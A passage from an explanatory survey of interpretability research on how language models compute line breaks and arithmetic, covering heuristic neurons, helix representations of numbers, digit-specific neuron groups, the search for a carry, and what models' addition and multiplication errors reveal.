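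A single such head gave similar outputs with 5 characters remaining and with 17, so the network combines several heads with different rotations, which together distinguish all the distances that matter. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature in the graph becomes active when the next word would be too long for the line. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

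Causal tests support this account. When the researchers ablated the six dimensions that contain the character count, the network became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts changed whether the network predicted a line break, even though the text was the same. Changing the number of characters remaining had a similar effect.

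The researchers also found something like an optical illusion. In one common format for listing changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" act as a separator. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", presumably because counting should sometimes start there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the network no longer predicted the line break. They tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the pairs with the largest effects were mainly ones used in code. The same symbols seem unlikely to mislead someone who can see the page, so the error is good evidence that the network uses a different method.

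The study leaves some parts of the process unexplained, including how the network combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words with multiple tokens. It is also unclear how widely networks use such curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models, using tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. They found them when a quantity could be read from individual tokens, but found messier or higher-dimensional patterns when the network had to combine information from different positions or extract it from the meaning of the text.

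### How far the tracing can be trusted

Both cases are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as existence proofs. The addition study shows that a language model can add by parallel estimates, but not how many of the model's other abilities work in a similarly unfamiliar way. Mechanisms that are easy to trace may also differ from those that are harder to trace. The results don't show what newer and larger models do.

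The work is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A year later, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a model that handles images, and human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph. Outsiders can't repeat the tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its parameters aren't public, but they can use the method on open models with the software released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from several organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

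The replacement model may also work differently from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the activity of both models and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. We should therefore be less confident in a long chain of features in a graph than in a single link, unless an intervention on the original network confirms the chain.

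The method's most serious gap is in explaining attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original network, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the network answered "B" because a feature marked that option as correct. It doesn't show the more interesting step, which is how the network identified 1945 as the right answer.

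*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention by the pairs of features that produce it. This helped with line breaking, where the crucial comparison happens within attention. It showed that features for the current count interacted with features for the width of the previous line, which led the researchers to the rotating heads. But the general problem is far from solved. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still began from the observation that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

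## Arithmetic in open-weight models: heuristics, helices and the search for a carry

Several groups have studied arithmetic in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They mostly agree that the networks do more than recall sums from their training text, but disagree about how to describe the computation and whether it counts as an algorithm.

### Simple rules in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked whether language models calculate by a general procedure, as children learn to do, or by memorising answers. They studied Meta's Llama 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving any of them extra training in arithmetic. One of their prompts was "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 reads and writes any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce 158 in one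 forward pass.

The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network matter for arithmetic. They ran the network on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activity, then ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP with its saved output from the first prompt. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that component had contributed to the answer.

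In the smaller Llama, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. The most important heads copied the two numbers and the operation sign to the final position of the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the network computed the answer. A probe could read the correct answer accurately only at that position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

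These heads and MLPs form a circuit, a part of the network that performs a particular task. To check that they had found most of it, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness, meaning only how much of the network's performance it preserved, on a scale from 0, with every component averaged out, to 1, for the intact network. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations.

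Most neurons in the later MLPs were also dispensable. About 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the performance, although each operation needed a partly different set. When the researchers plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers, many showed patterns that a person could describe in words. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to numbers with certain digits in certain places, or to two equal numbers. In subtraction, a neuron for equal numbers can promote the answer 0. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

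Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule a heuristic. Several heuristics could together select 158. For example, one neuron might promote numbers from 150 to 180, another even numbers, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three rules. A fourth neuron that promotes numbers from 130 to 160 would then put 158 ahead. In this "bag of heuristics", as the researchers call it, no neuron has to identify the answer by itself, and the neurons can contribute in any order.

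They also wrote a program to match neurons to rules. It listed the prompts on which a neuron contributed most and counted the neuron as following a rule if the rule applied to at least 60 per cent of those prompts. For each operation, the program classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons.

### Removing the rules

A neuron that matches a rule may still have no effect on the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, they switched off all the neurons of a given type, such as those that respond to an even first number. They then tested the network on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy usually fell further on the problems to which the rule applied, where it dropped by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent.

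If every rule were essential, accuracy should have fallen to almost nothing. The paper gives two reasons why it didn't. Some neurons don't respond to problems their rule covers, and several types of rule support each answer, so the others can make up for a missing one.

In the other experiment, they used the numbers in each problem to work out which rules should apply, then switched off neurons that followed those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, because the rules predicted which neurons would matter for each problem.

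Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, so the researchers could check whether it had used another method before the heuristics. They found no sign of one. From the first copy that was good at arithmetic onward, removing the relevant heuristic neurons ruined the answers, and more of the final set of heuristics appeared as training continued. This fits the argument that training reinforces whatever improves predictions, since each new heuristic could make some correct answers a little more likely.

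The same rules also seem to work when a problem is written in a different form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared problems written in symbols, in words and as computer code, and found that neurons in several Llama models mostly kept the same type of rule, though less consistently for division.

Nikankin and colleagues point out two limits of their study. They chose the categories by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and the network may divide the work up differently. All four models can also put several digits in one token, whereas column addition depends on handling the digits separately, and the researchers accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. In addition, a match of 60 per cent allows for a good deal of activity that the rule doesn't explain.

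### Numbers on a helix

A list of rules describes what individual neurons respond to, but not how the network represents 226 or 68. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) began with the representation. It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77 and 98 per cent of them right.

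When they compared GPT-J's activity for successive numbers, one part of it changed steadily as the numbers grew. Other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A quantity that rises steadily while also going round in a circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. If the staircase has ten steps to a turn, 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another. The representation that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose has several such circles sharing one upward direction:

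*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Here *a* is the number and *h*(*a*) is the network's activity for it. *T* is the period, the number of steps in one full turn, and each period contributes a cosine and a sine. With the straight part, this makes nine quantities. The matrix *C*, fitted to the data, maps these nine quantities into the network's much longer vectors. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people count in tens.

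Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees. For 36 + 59, the first number ends in 6 and lies at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, while the second ends in 9 and lies at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 degrees is five steps, the sum ends in 5. Moving the hand of a clock works the same way, so researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

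The circle with a period of 100 gives more of the answer. Each step on it is 3.6 degrees, so 36 and 59 lie at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. These angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. This circle would be enough on its own for sums below 100, but an error of 3.6 degrees would change the answer by one. Circles with shorter periods help because neighbouring numbers are further apart on them. On the circle with a period of 2, odd and even numbers lie on opposite sides, so an imprecise reading still rules out 94 and 96.

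To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in an addition problem, then replaced the network's activity for the new number with the original number's point on the fitted helix. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the network's full original activity. A standard compression method with the same number of dimensions achieved only 6.1. Removing the helix from the activity did roughly as much damage as removing all the activity. These results are good evidence that the helix contains most of what the network uses for addition. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the network probably also represents numbers in ways that the helix leaves out.

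The study then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the MLPs take in helices for the two numbers and produce a helix for their sum, but they couldn't isolate the calculation in between, which is the crucial step. They suspect that the network uses trigonometric identities like cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which require multiplying the cosines and sines of the two angles.

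### Earlier networks and the origin of the periods

The idea came from much smaller networks that researchers had trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. With a limit of 113, for instance, 100 + 20 = 7. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer solved such problems by adding angles. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found that some similar networks used another method, the Pizza algorithm, which also places numbers on circles but works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. So two networks can represent numbers in the same way and still use different algorithms.

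Small networks have an obvious reason to use circles when their task is cyclic, but it is less clear why a network trained on ordinary text should do so. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including models that aren't transformers, and in older systems that represent each word with a fixed vector. The same patterns appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write 50 and 100 more often than 51 and 101.

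Even a count, which can't add, can show repeating patterns, so these patterns alone don't show that a network has learned anything useful about numbers. Fu and colleagues tested this by training probes to identify a number's last digit from the vector for its token. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes scored 85 on a transformer's vectors. They scored about 0 on those of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on the same text, although its repeating patterns were stronger. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit differed so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

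The researchers then altered the training text to see what the transformer had learned from. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer suited the surrounding words, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced each number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The repeating patterns remained after both changes. The useful representation therefore depends on which words and numbers occur together.

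In another experiment, transformers trained from scratch only on addition in base 10 came to represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The periods thus partly reflect how people write numbers, even though a network may add 36 and 59 in a way that no school teaches.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so we might have expected a model that can add angles to move six steps round the circle from August to February instead.

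They found this by copying activity between prompts. They used a search procedure to identify the part of the activity in each task that determined the answer. When they copied this part from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they led to different numbers in this test, so the network had not yet converted the sum to a month. The same was true of weekdays and hours.

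When the model named the wrong month, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. In 63 per cent of tests on month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transferred activity produced the right sum (30 in this example).

Much of this addition takes place in the layer 18 MLP. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP, that serve all four tasks. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes a short vector on its group's circle. That vector alone may not point to the sum, but the group's vectors add up to one that does. Switching off only the two neurons with a period of 2 moved probability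 to neighbouring answers, as expected if they distinguish odd sums from even ones.

This partly supplies the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron in a Llama MLP computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. When the question was about months, weekdays or hours, in most of the 28 neurons one sum responded to the starting point and the other to the number of steps. Multiplying them gives the kind of product that the formula for adding angles requires. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both sums, which makes the calculation harder to interpret. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply in this way, so it must add in some other way.

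Whether Llama's method resembles a person's depends on how finely we compare them. Someone asked for the month six months after August might count on their fingers, or work out that 8 + 6 = 14 and subtract 12. The second method, like Llama's, produces 14 as an intermediate result, but few people would find 14 by combining its remainders on several circles. The study covered only one model and only forward steps, and did not cover how the model converts 14 to February.

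### Units, tens and hundreds

The circles with periods of 10 and 100 are clearly related to decimal digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. Their main models were again two sizes of Llama 3, along with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

They began with sums that involve no carrying. For each neuron, they measured how clearly its activity distinguished different pairs of digits in one column. A neuron sensitive to the units should behave similarly for 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, since both require 7 + 1. The groups of neurons they found for different columns were largely separate.

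They then tried to change one digit at a time. They ran Llama on 347 + 231, which equals 578, but replaced the activity of the units group with its activity for 261 + 512, which equals 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573, with the 5 and 7 from the original sum and the 3 from the other. In the smaller Llama, changing the units produced the intended mixture in 51 per cent of addition problems. Changing the tens worked in 33 per cent and changing the hundreds in 68.5 per cent. In the larger Llama, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

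These rates are far from perfect, but when the probability of the original answer fell, much of it usually went to the intended mixture, and little went to answers in which the wrong digit had changed. This supports the idea that the columns are processed separately. However, the groups were very large, containing on average about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer for addition in the smaller Llama. The researchers selected neurons by what they respond to, not by how much they affect the answer, so many neurons in a group may have little effect on it.

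The network produces all three digits in one forward pass, with the groups operating in parallel. It therefore divides the problem into columns, as people do, but does not process them in order.

Baeumel and colleagues also examined Google's Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. It starts its answer to 347 + 231 with 5 and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later forward passes. The researchers found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens digit that mostly disappears in later layers, and none for the units digit. They suggest that the tens group checks whether a carry will change the first digit. So how developers choose to split numbers into tokens before training affects how the network divides its work.

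### The search for a carried one

Column addition relies on carrying to combine the separate column sums into the right answer. If researchers found a part of the network that represents the carry and controls the answer as a carry should, that would be strong evidence that the network uses something like column addition.

Some probing results suggest that models compute a carry. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct as it added three-digit numbers. By layer 19 of 32, the probes predicted with almost 100 per cent accuracy whether each column produced a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also uses probes to look for carries and for a continuous "carry potential", which measures how much the digits so far contribute towards a carry.

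But a carry is easy to work out once you know the answer. In 36 + 59 = 95, the tens digits add up to 8 and the answer's tens digit is 9, so there must have been a carry. Yan's probes could read the sum by about the same layer as the carries, so we may be able to infer the carry from the network's activity even if the network didn't use it to reach the answer. Yan accepts that the results don't show the model following a human algorithm. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write out column addition, gives the same warning about its own probes for carries.

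*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for methods that examine the inside of networks, includes an addition test that requires an intervention. It uses a simple version of column addition in which the carry is either 0 or 1. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Changing only the carry to 0 makes the answer 32. The test is to find a part of the network's activity that can be changed with the same effect. If researchers replace that part during 17 + 25 with the corresponding activity from a problem without a carry, such as 30 + 47, the network should answer 32.

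Mueller and colleagues tried several methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The most successful one on Llama uses training to find directions in the network's activity that act like the carry when swapped between sums. At the best layer, the swap produced the answer predicted by column addition in 65 per cent of tests. The same method reached 91 per cent when used on Llama to find the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. No method did better than chance on Gemma, which reads numbers one digit at a time. They describe the Llama result as only a faint sign of success.

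They suggest that these networks may have no carry, or may represent it in a more complicated form than a set of directions. Researchers can test the second possibility with more flexible search methods, as some entrants did in a competition based on the benchmark. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on that competition, warns that very flexible methods may be able to locate almost any variable. If so, finding a carry with such a method would be weak evidence that the network uses it.

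*Parasite Features* (2026) gives a concrete example of this worry. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but the paper notes that searches limited to rotating the model's activity can't match that activity to a carry. It also uses this task to illustrate "parasite features", which can appear to act as the carry but affect the answer through a spurious pathway. Even when an exchange succeeds, researchers therefore need to check that the network normally uses the pathway through which the exchange works.

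Some networks do represent carries. *PLOT* (2026) uses interventions to locate them in a small recurrent network trained to add binary numbers. The network receives the digits one pair at a time, from right to left, and has to pass information about earlier digits forward. Yan also cites research in which a two-layer transformer trained on addition learned the carrying procedure, and studies that attribute carrying to particular components of larger language models. The failure in *MIB* therefore applies to certain networks and methods, not to neural networks in general.

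In their experiments on separate digits, Baeumel and colleagues again started with 347 + 231 = 578, but this time replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group also passed on a carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but the old tens digit, rose more than that of 582. The group determines the units digit, and something else apparently determines whether the tens digit goes up.

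That something need not be a carry, because on a circle with a period of 100, 36 and 59 lead to 95 without passing anything between columns. A rough estimate of the sum can also decide between 85 and 95, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Either way, the network would produce the correct tens digit without representing a separate 1 to pass between columns. For Llama on two-digit sums, this seems the more likely explanation of the present results, and it would also explain why the carry is easy to read but hard to exchange. The evidence doesn't yet rule out a carry in some form that the searches missed.

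### One process at different levels of detail

The three accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different things. The helix is a representation of numbers, and a heuristic is a rule about when a neuron is active. A neuron can respond to even results by using the circle with a period of 2, to a certain last digit by using the circle with a period of 10, and to a range of results by using the longest period or the straight part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could replace the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves with these periods and keep roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

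Baeumel and colleagues suggest that at least some heuristics are fragments of the digit groups. They looked at some of their most selective neurons and found a rule for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The comparison was small and informal, but the suggestion makes sense arithmetically, because whether a number is even depends only on its last digit and whether it lies between 900 and 999 only on its hundreds digit.

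Nikankin and colleagues think the repeating patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism. Some of their rules use remainders after division by numbers such as 3, 7 and 9, which don't match any period of the helix. Fu and colleagues found that probes could hardly recover these remainders from the vectors for number tokens. Either the network computes them later, or some neurons match these rules by accident.

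The accounts also differ on how closely the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron adds a little support for answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer collects the most. In the account by Feucht and colleagues, a neuron's contribution can be understood only in combination with others on the same circle. Their 28 neurons are good evidence for such coordination in one layer of Llama 3.1, but the whole process involves many layers. More loosely related rules could still account for much of the computation elsewhere, especially for multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix influenced Llama's answers less than those of the other two models they tested, and they allow that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that a network combines.

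For addition, heuristics, helices and digit groups look more like descriptions of one process at different levels of detail than three rival methods. No one has yet combined them into a complete account of how even one model adds.

### Whether this is arithmetic without algorithms

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a robust method that works for new problems as well as familiar ones. They cite the imperfect accuracy of Llama 3 8B as evidence that it has no such method. A bag of heuristics would still count as an algorithm in Marr's sense, so the paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests.

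That conclusion is hard to reach by examining neurons one at a time. The circuit that adds numbers in a computer consists of simple parts, each with a rule such as "produce 1 if exactly one input is 1". If we listed the parts without tracing their connections, we would have a bag of rules, and removing some of them would spoil certain sums more than others, even though the whole circuit carries out an addition algorithm. Whether a network carries out such an algorithm depends on how its rules fit together, which the ablation experiments were not designed to show.

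Later evidence suggests more organisation than the word "bag" implies. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats the addition mechanism that Llama uses for numbers, months and hours as a general and reliable algorithm. It argues that we can expect the model to handle new examples as long as it keeps using that mechanism. The reuse of one mechanism across these tasks is hard to explain if the network has separate memorised rules for each type of question. But "reliable" is too generous, because the model often fails to turn its correct sum into the right month.

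The mechanism also has a limited range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits, even though the model had good internal representations of last digits. This failure shows that the model lacks a procedure that works for numbers of any length, but it may still have an algorithm for short ones. The paper also notes that longer numbers test the model's ability to represent numbers as well as its ability to add them.

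The claim that these models use no algorithm is therefore too strong, at least for addition. The best-studied Llama models seem to add numbers that fit in one token with a compact, reusable procedure that is neither a table of memorised sums nor the method children learn. The evidence for such a procedure is weaker for multiplication and division, where researchers have found heuristics but have no comparable account of how they fit together. It is also weaker for models that process numbers one digit at a time, because these models solve a different problem in each forward pass and have been studied much less.

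## What errors reveal about the underlying process

As Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, so researchers can learn something about a system's method from its mistakes, even without looking inside the system. A child who sometimes forgets to carry may write 85 for 36 + 59, but won't make that mistake with 36 + 52, which requires no carrying. A system that estimates the size of the sum doesn't carry, so it should instead have trouble wherever a small error in its estimate would change a digit.

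This approach is particularly useful for models that write one digit per token, because researchers know less about their internals. These models write their answers from left to right, so unlike someone doing column addition, they have to produce the first digit before any of the digits it depends on.

### Guessing the carry

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposed that when models add numbers, they choose each digit by looking one column ahead and no further. In 147 + 293, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13. A carry from the units could raise the 13 to 14, but the tens column passes on a 1 either way, so the first digit of the answer, 440, must be 4.

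A system that ignores the units digits can only guess whether the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 is 3 or 4. The tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 4 if the units produce a carry and 3 if they don't. Since 7 + 5 = 12, there is a carry, and the answer is 402.

With two numbers, the rule gives the correct first digit unless the next column adds up to 9, when its answer amounts to a guess that is right half the time. That is one of the 19 possible sums from 0 to 18, so the paper predicts an accuracy of (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19, or 97.4 per cent, for the first digit. On 5,000 additions of three-digit numbers, Google's Gemma 7B got the first digit right 97.1 per cent of the time and Mistral 7B 94.6 per cent. When the prompt included a solved example, their accuracy rose to 98.0 and 97.5 per cent.

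The match is less exact than it looks because the 19 sums are not equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule should be right about 95 per cent of the time, and three of the four results are better than that.

A more detailed test used five sets of 100 problems with different patterns of carrying. Gemma and Mistral both got the first digit right in at least 99 per cent of problems when the tens digits didn't add up to 9, but in only 71 to 86 per cent when they did. Some of these harder problems, such as 256 + 142 = 398, involve no carrying and are as easy as any others with column addition, yet Gemma got the first digit wrong in 14 per cent of them and Mistral in 29 per cent.

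These results support the idea that the models look mainly at the next column, but they don't fit random guessing or a fixed guess about the carry. A model that always assumed there was no carry would do well on sums like 256 + 142 and badly on sums like 246 + 155, where a carry from the units passes through the tens. Both models got well over half of each kind right, so they must have had some information about the units. Probes found little of this information, identifying the last digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time while the models were producing the first digit, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

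Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to guess. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and the predicted accuracy falls to 88 per cent, or 85 per cent if we account for how often each column sum occurs. Gemma reached about 91 per cent and Mistral about 81 per cent when given a solved example.

Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits at a time, had no trouble with the three-digit problems. But Baeumel and colleagues found the same weakness when its answer needed two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add to 9, and a carry from the tens has to pass through them to reach the thousands. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on such problems. This suggests that the weakness comes from writing the answer in pieces, whatever their size. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may look further ahead.

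### Errors near round numbers

*The Shape of Addition* proposes that the network makes a noisy estimate of the sum of everything to the right of the current digit, which would allow the network to get some carries right and others wrong. For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, that sum is 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds. This is the carry potential, and its whole-number part, 1, is the correct carry. An error of 0.4 in either direction wouldn't change the carry. In 147 + 255, however, the potential is 1.02, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry. In 256 + 142 it is 0.98, so a slight overestimate would add an incorrect carry.

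Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that δ is the fractional part of the potential. The chance of an error is then approximately

*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ),

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term is the risk of losing a carry and the second is the risk of adding one. If σ is 0.05, the chance of an error is about 34 per cent for 147 + 255 and practically zero for 123 + 392 + 136.

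The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common where the potential was close to a whole number and rare halfway between. The formula fitted best with the noise, σ, at about 0.05, where it explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. At one answer position they examined closely, 93 per cent of the wrong digits were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. The noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

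In one of the paper's examples, the correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions place. The parts of the three numbers below the millions place add up to 899,060, which is fairly close to a million, and the model apparently treated that total as if it had reached a million.

The same formula may explain why Gemma and Mistral did better than a coin toss. With σ at 0.05, a model should get the first digit right a little over 70 per cent of the time when the tens digits add to 9. That is near the bottom of the range Baeumel and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and much longer sums.

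The errors also correspond to a pattern in Qwen's last layer, where the activity forms ten regions, one for each digit the model might write. Most errors lie in the sparse zones between neighbouring regions. When the researchers pushed the activity from the region for 4 towards the region for 5, the digit switched to 5 sooner for problems near the boundary than for those further away. But such a push in the last layer would probably turn a 4 into a 5 whatever had caused the original error, so this result provides little evidence about carrying.

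In another, more informative experiment, the researchers reconstructed each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential. The result was right 86.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the column sum with its true value raised this to 90.5 per cent, while replacing the carry with its true value raised it to 96 per cent. So the carry information appears to be less reliable.

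### How people's slips would differ

A person who forgets to carry also gets a digit wrong by one, so a single wrong answer may look the same, but the two processes differ in which problems cause errors. Both 123 + 392 + 136 and 147 + 255 require carrying a 1 into the hundreds. Someone who tends to forget carries could write 551 for the first as easily as 302 for the second. The noisy estimate makes the first problem easy and the second hard. It also causes errors on 256 + 142, which requires no carrying.

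The models' errors look more like those we might expect from someone estimating in their head. It is easier to see that 47 + 93 exceeds 100 than that 47 + 55 does. This fits the tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model used a rough estimate to get the tens digit right. But people's mental arithmetic may not fail this way. Researchers could test this by giving people the same problems, with and without paper, and checking whether their errors also cluster near whole-number potentials.

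### Multiplication errors that stay odd or even

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) looked for the same pattern in multiplication. Five small open models answered 16,991 problems, from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit, without written steps. The noisy-estimate formula failed to predict their error rates. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit problems, it did worse than assuming the same error rate for every problem (*R*² = −1.74).

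Multiplication may be too complicated for a formula with only one source of noise, because the network has to compute several products as well as add them. The carries are also much larger. When three numbers are added, the potential can't exceed 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17.

The wrong answers were still far from random. Those from Qwen3.5-2B missed the correct product by only 1.1 per cent on average, and its wrong digits showed a pattern that the researchers hadn't seen in addition problems. In 92.7 per cent of the 3,542 cases where the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even. For example, if it got the tens digit of 47 × 36 = 1,692 wrong, it was more likely to write 1,672 than 1,682. Wrong digits chosen at random would match in this way only 44.4 per cent of the time, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

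We wouldn't expect this from long multiplication. Someone who forgets to carry the 3 in 25 × 6 writes 120 instead of 150, which changes the tens digit from odd to even. Forgetting a carry of 2 or 4 would leave an odd digit odd, but carries can be odd or even.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit the evidence that networks represent numbers on circles with different periods. A circle with a period of 2 reflects only the last digit's parity, so to tell whether the tens digit is odd, the network would need something like a circle with a period of 20 or a separate representation of the tens digit. The study examined only outputs, so it can't show which of these, if either, the model uses.

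The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama and Gemma got fewer than 30 per cent of the problems right, so guesses may have hidden a similar pattern. Accuracy is less likely to explain the difference between the Qwen models, because Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate overall than Qwen3.5-2B, yet its wrong digits matched much less often. Models in the same family can therefore have similar scores but make different kinds of error.

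### The dispute over Python transcripts

In 2023, two writers on the discussion site LessWrong disagreed about what it means when a model's errors look human. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a reader called faul_sname argued that models make mistakes rather like those of a person who isn't paying much attention.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to continue a transcript of someone using Python, a programming language that can show the result of each command as the user enters it. The transcript set *a* to 3 and *b* to 5, then swapped their values. The model correctly predicted 15 for *a* × *b*, but predicted 1.0 for *a* / *b* instead of about 1.67. It then correctly gave the value of *a* as 5, but again predicted 1.0 for *a* / *b*.

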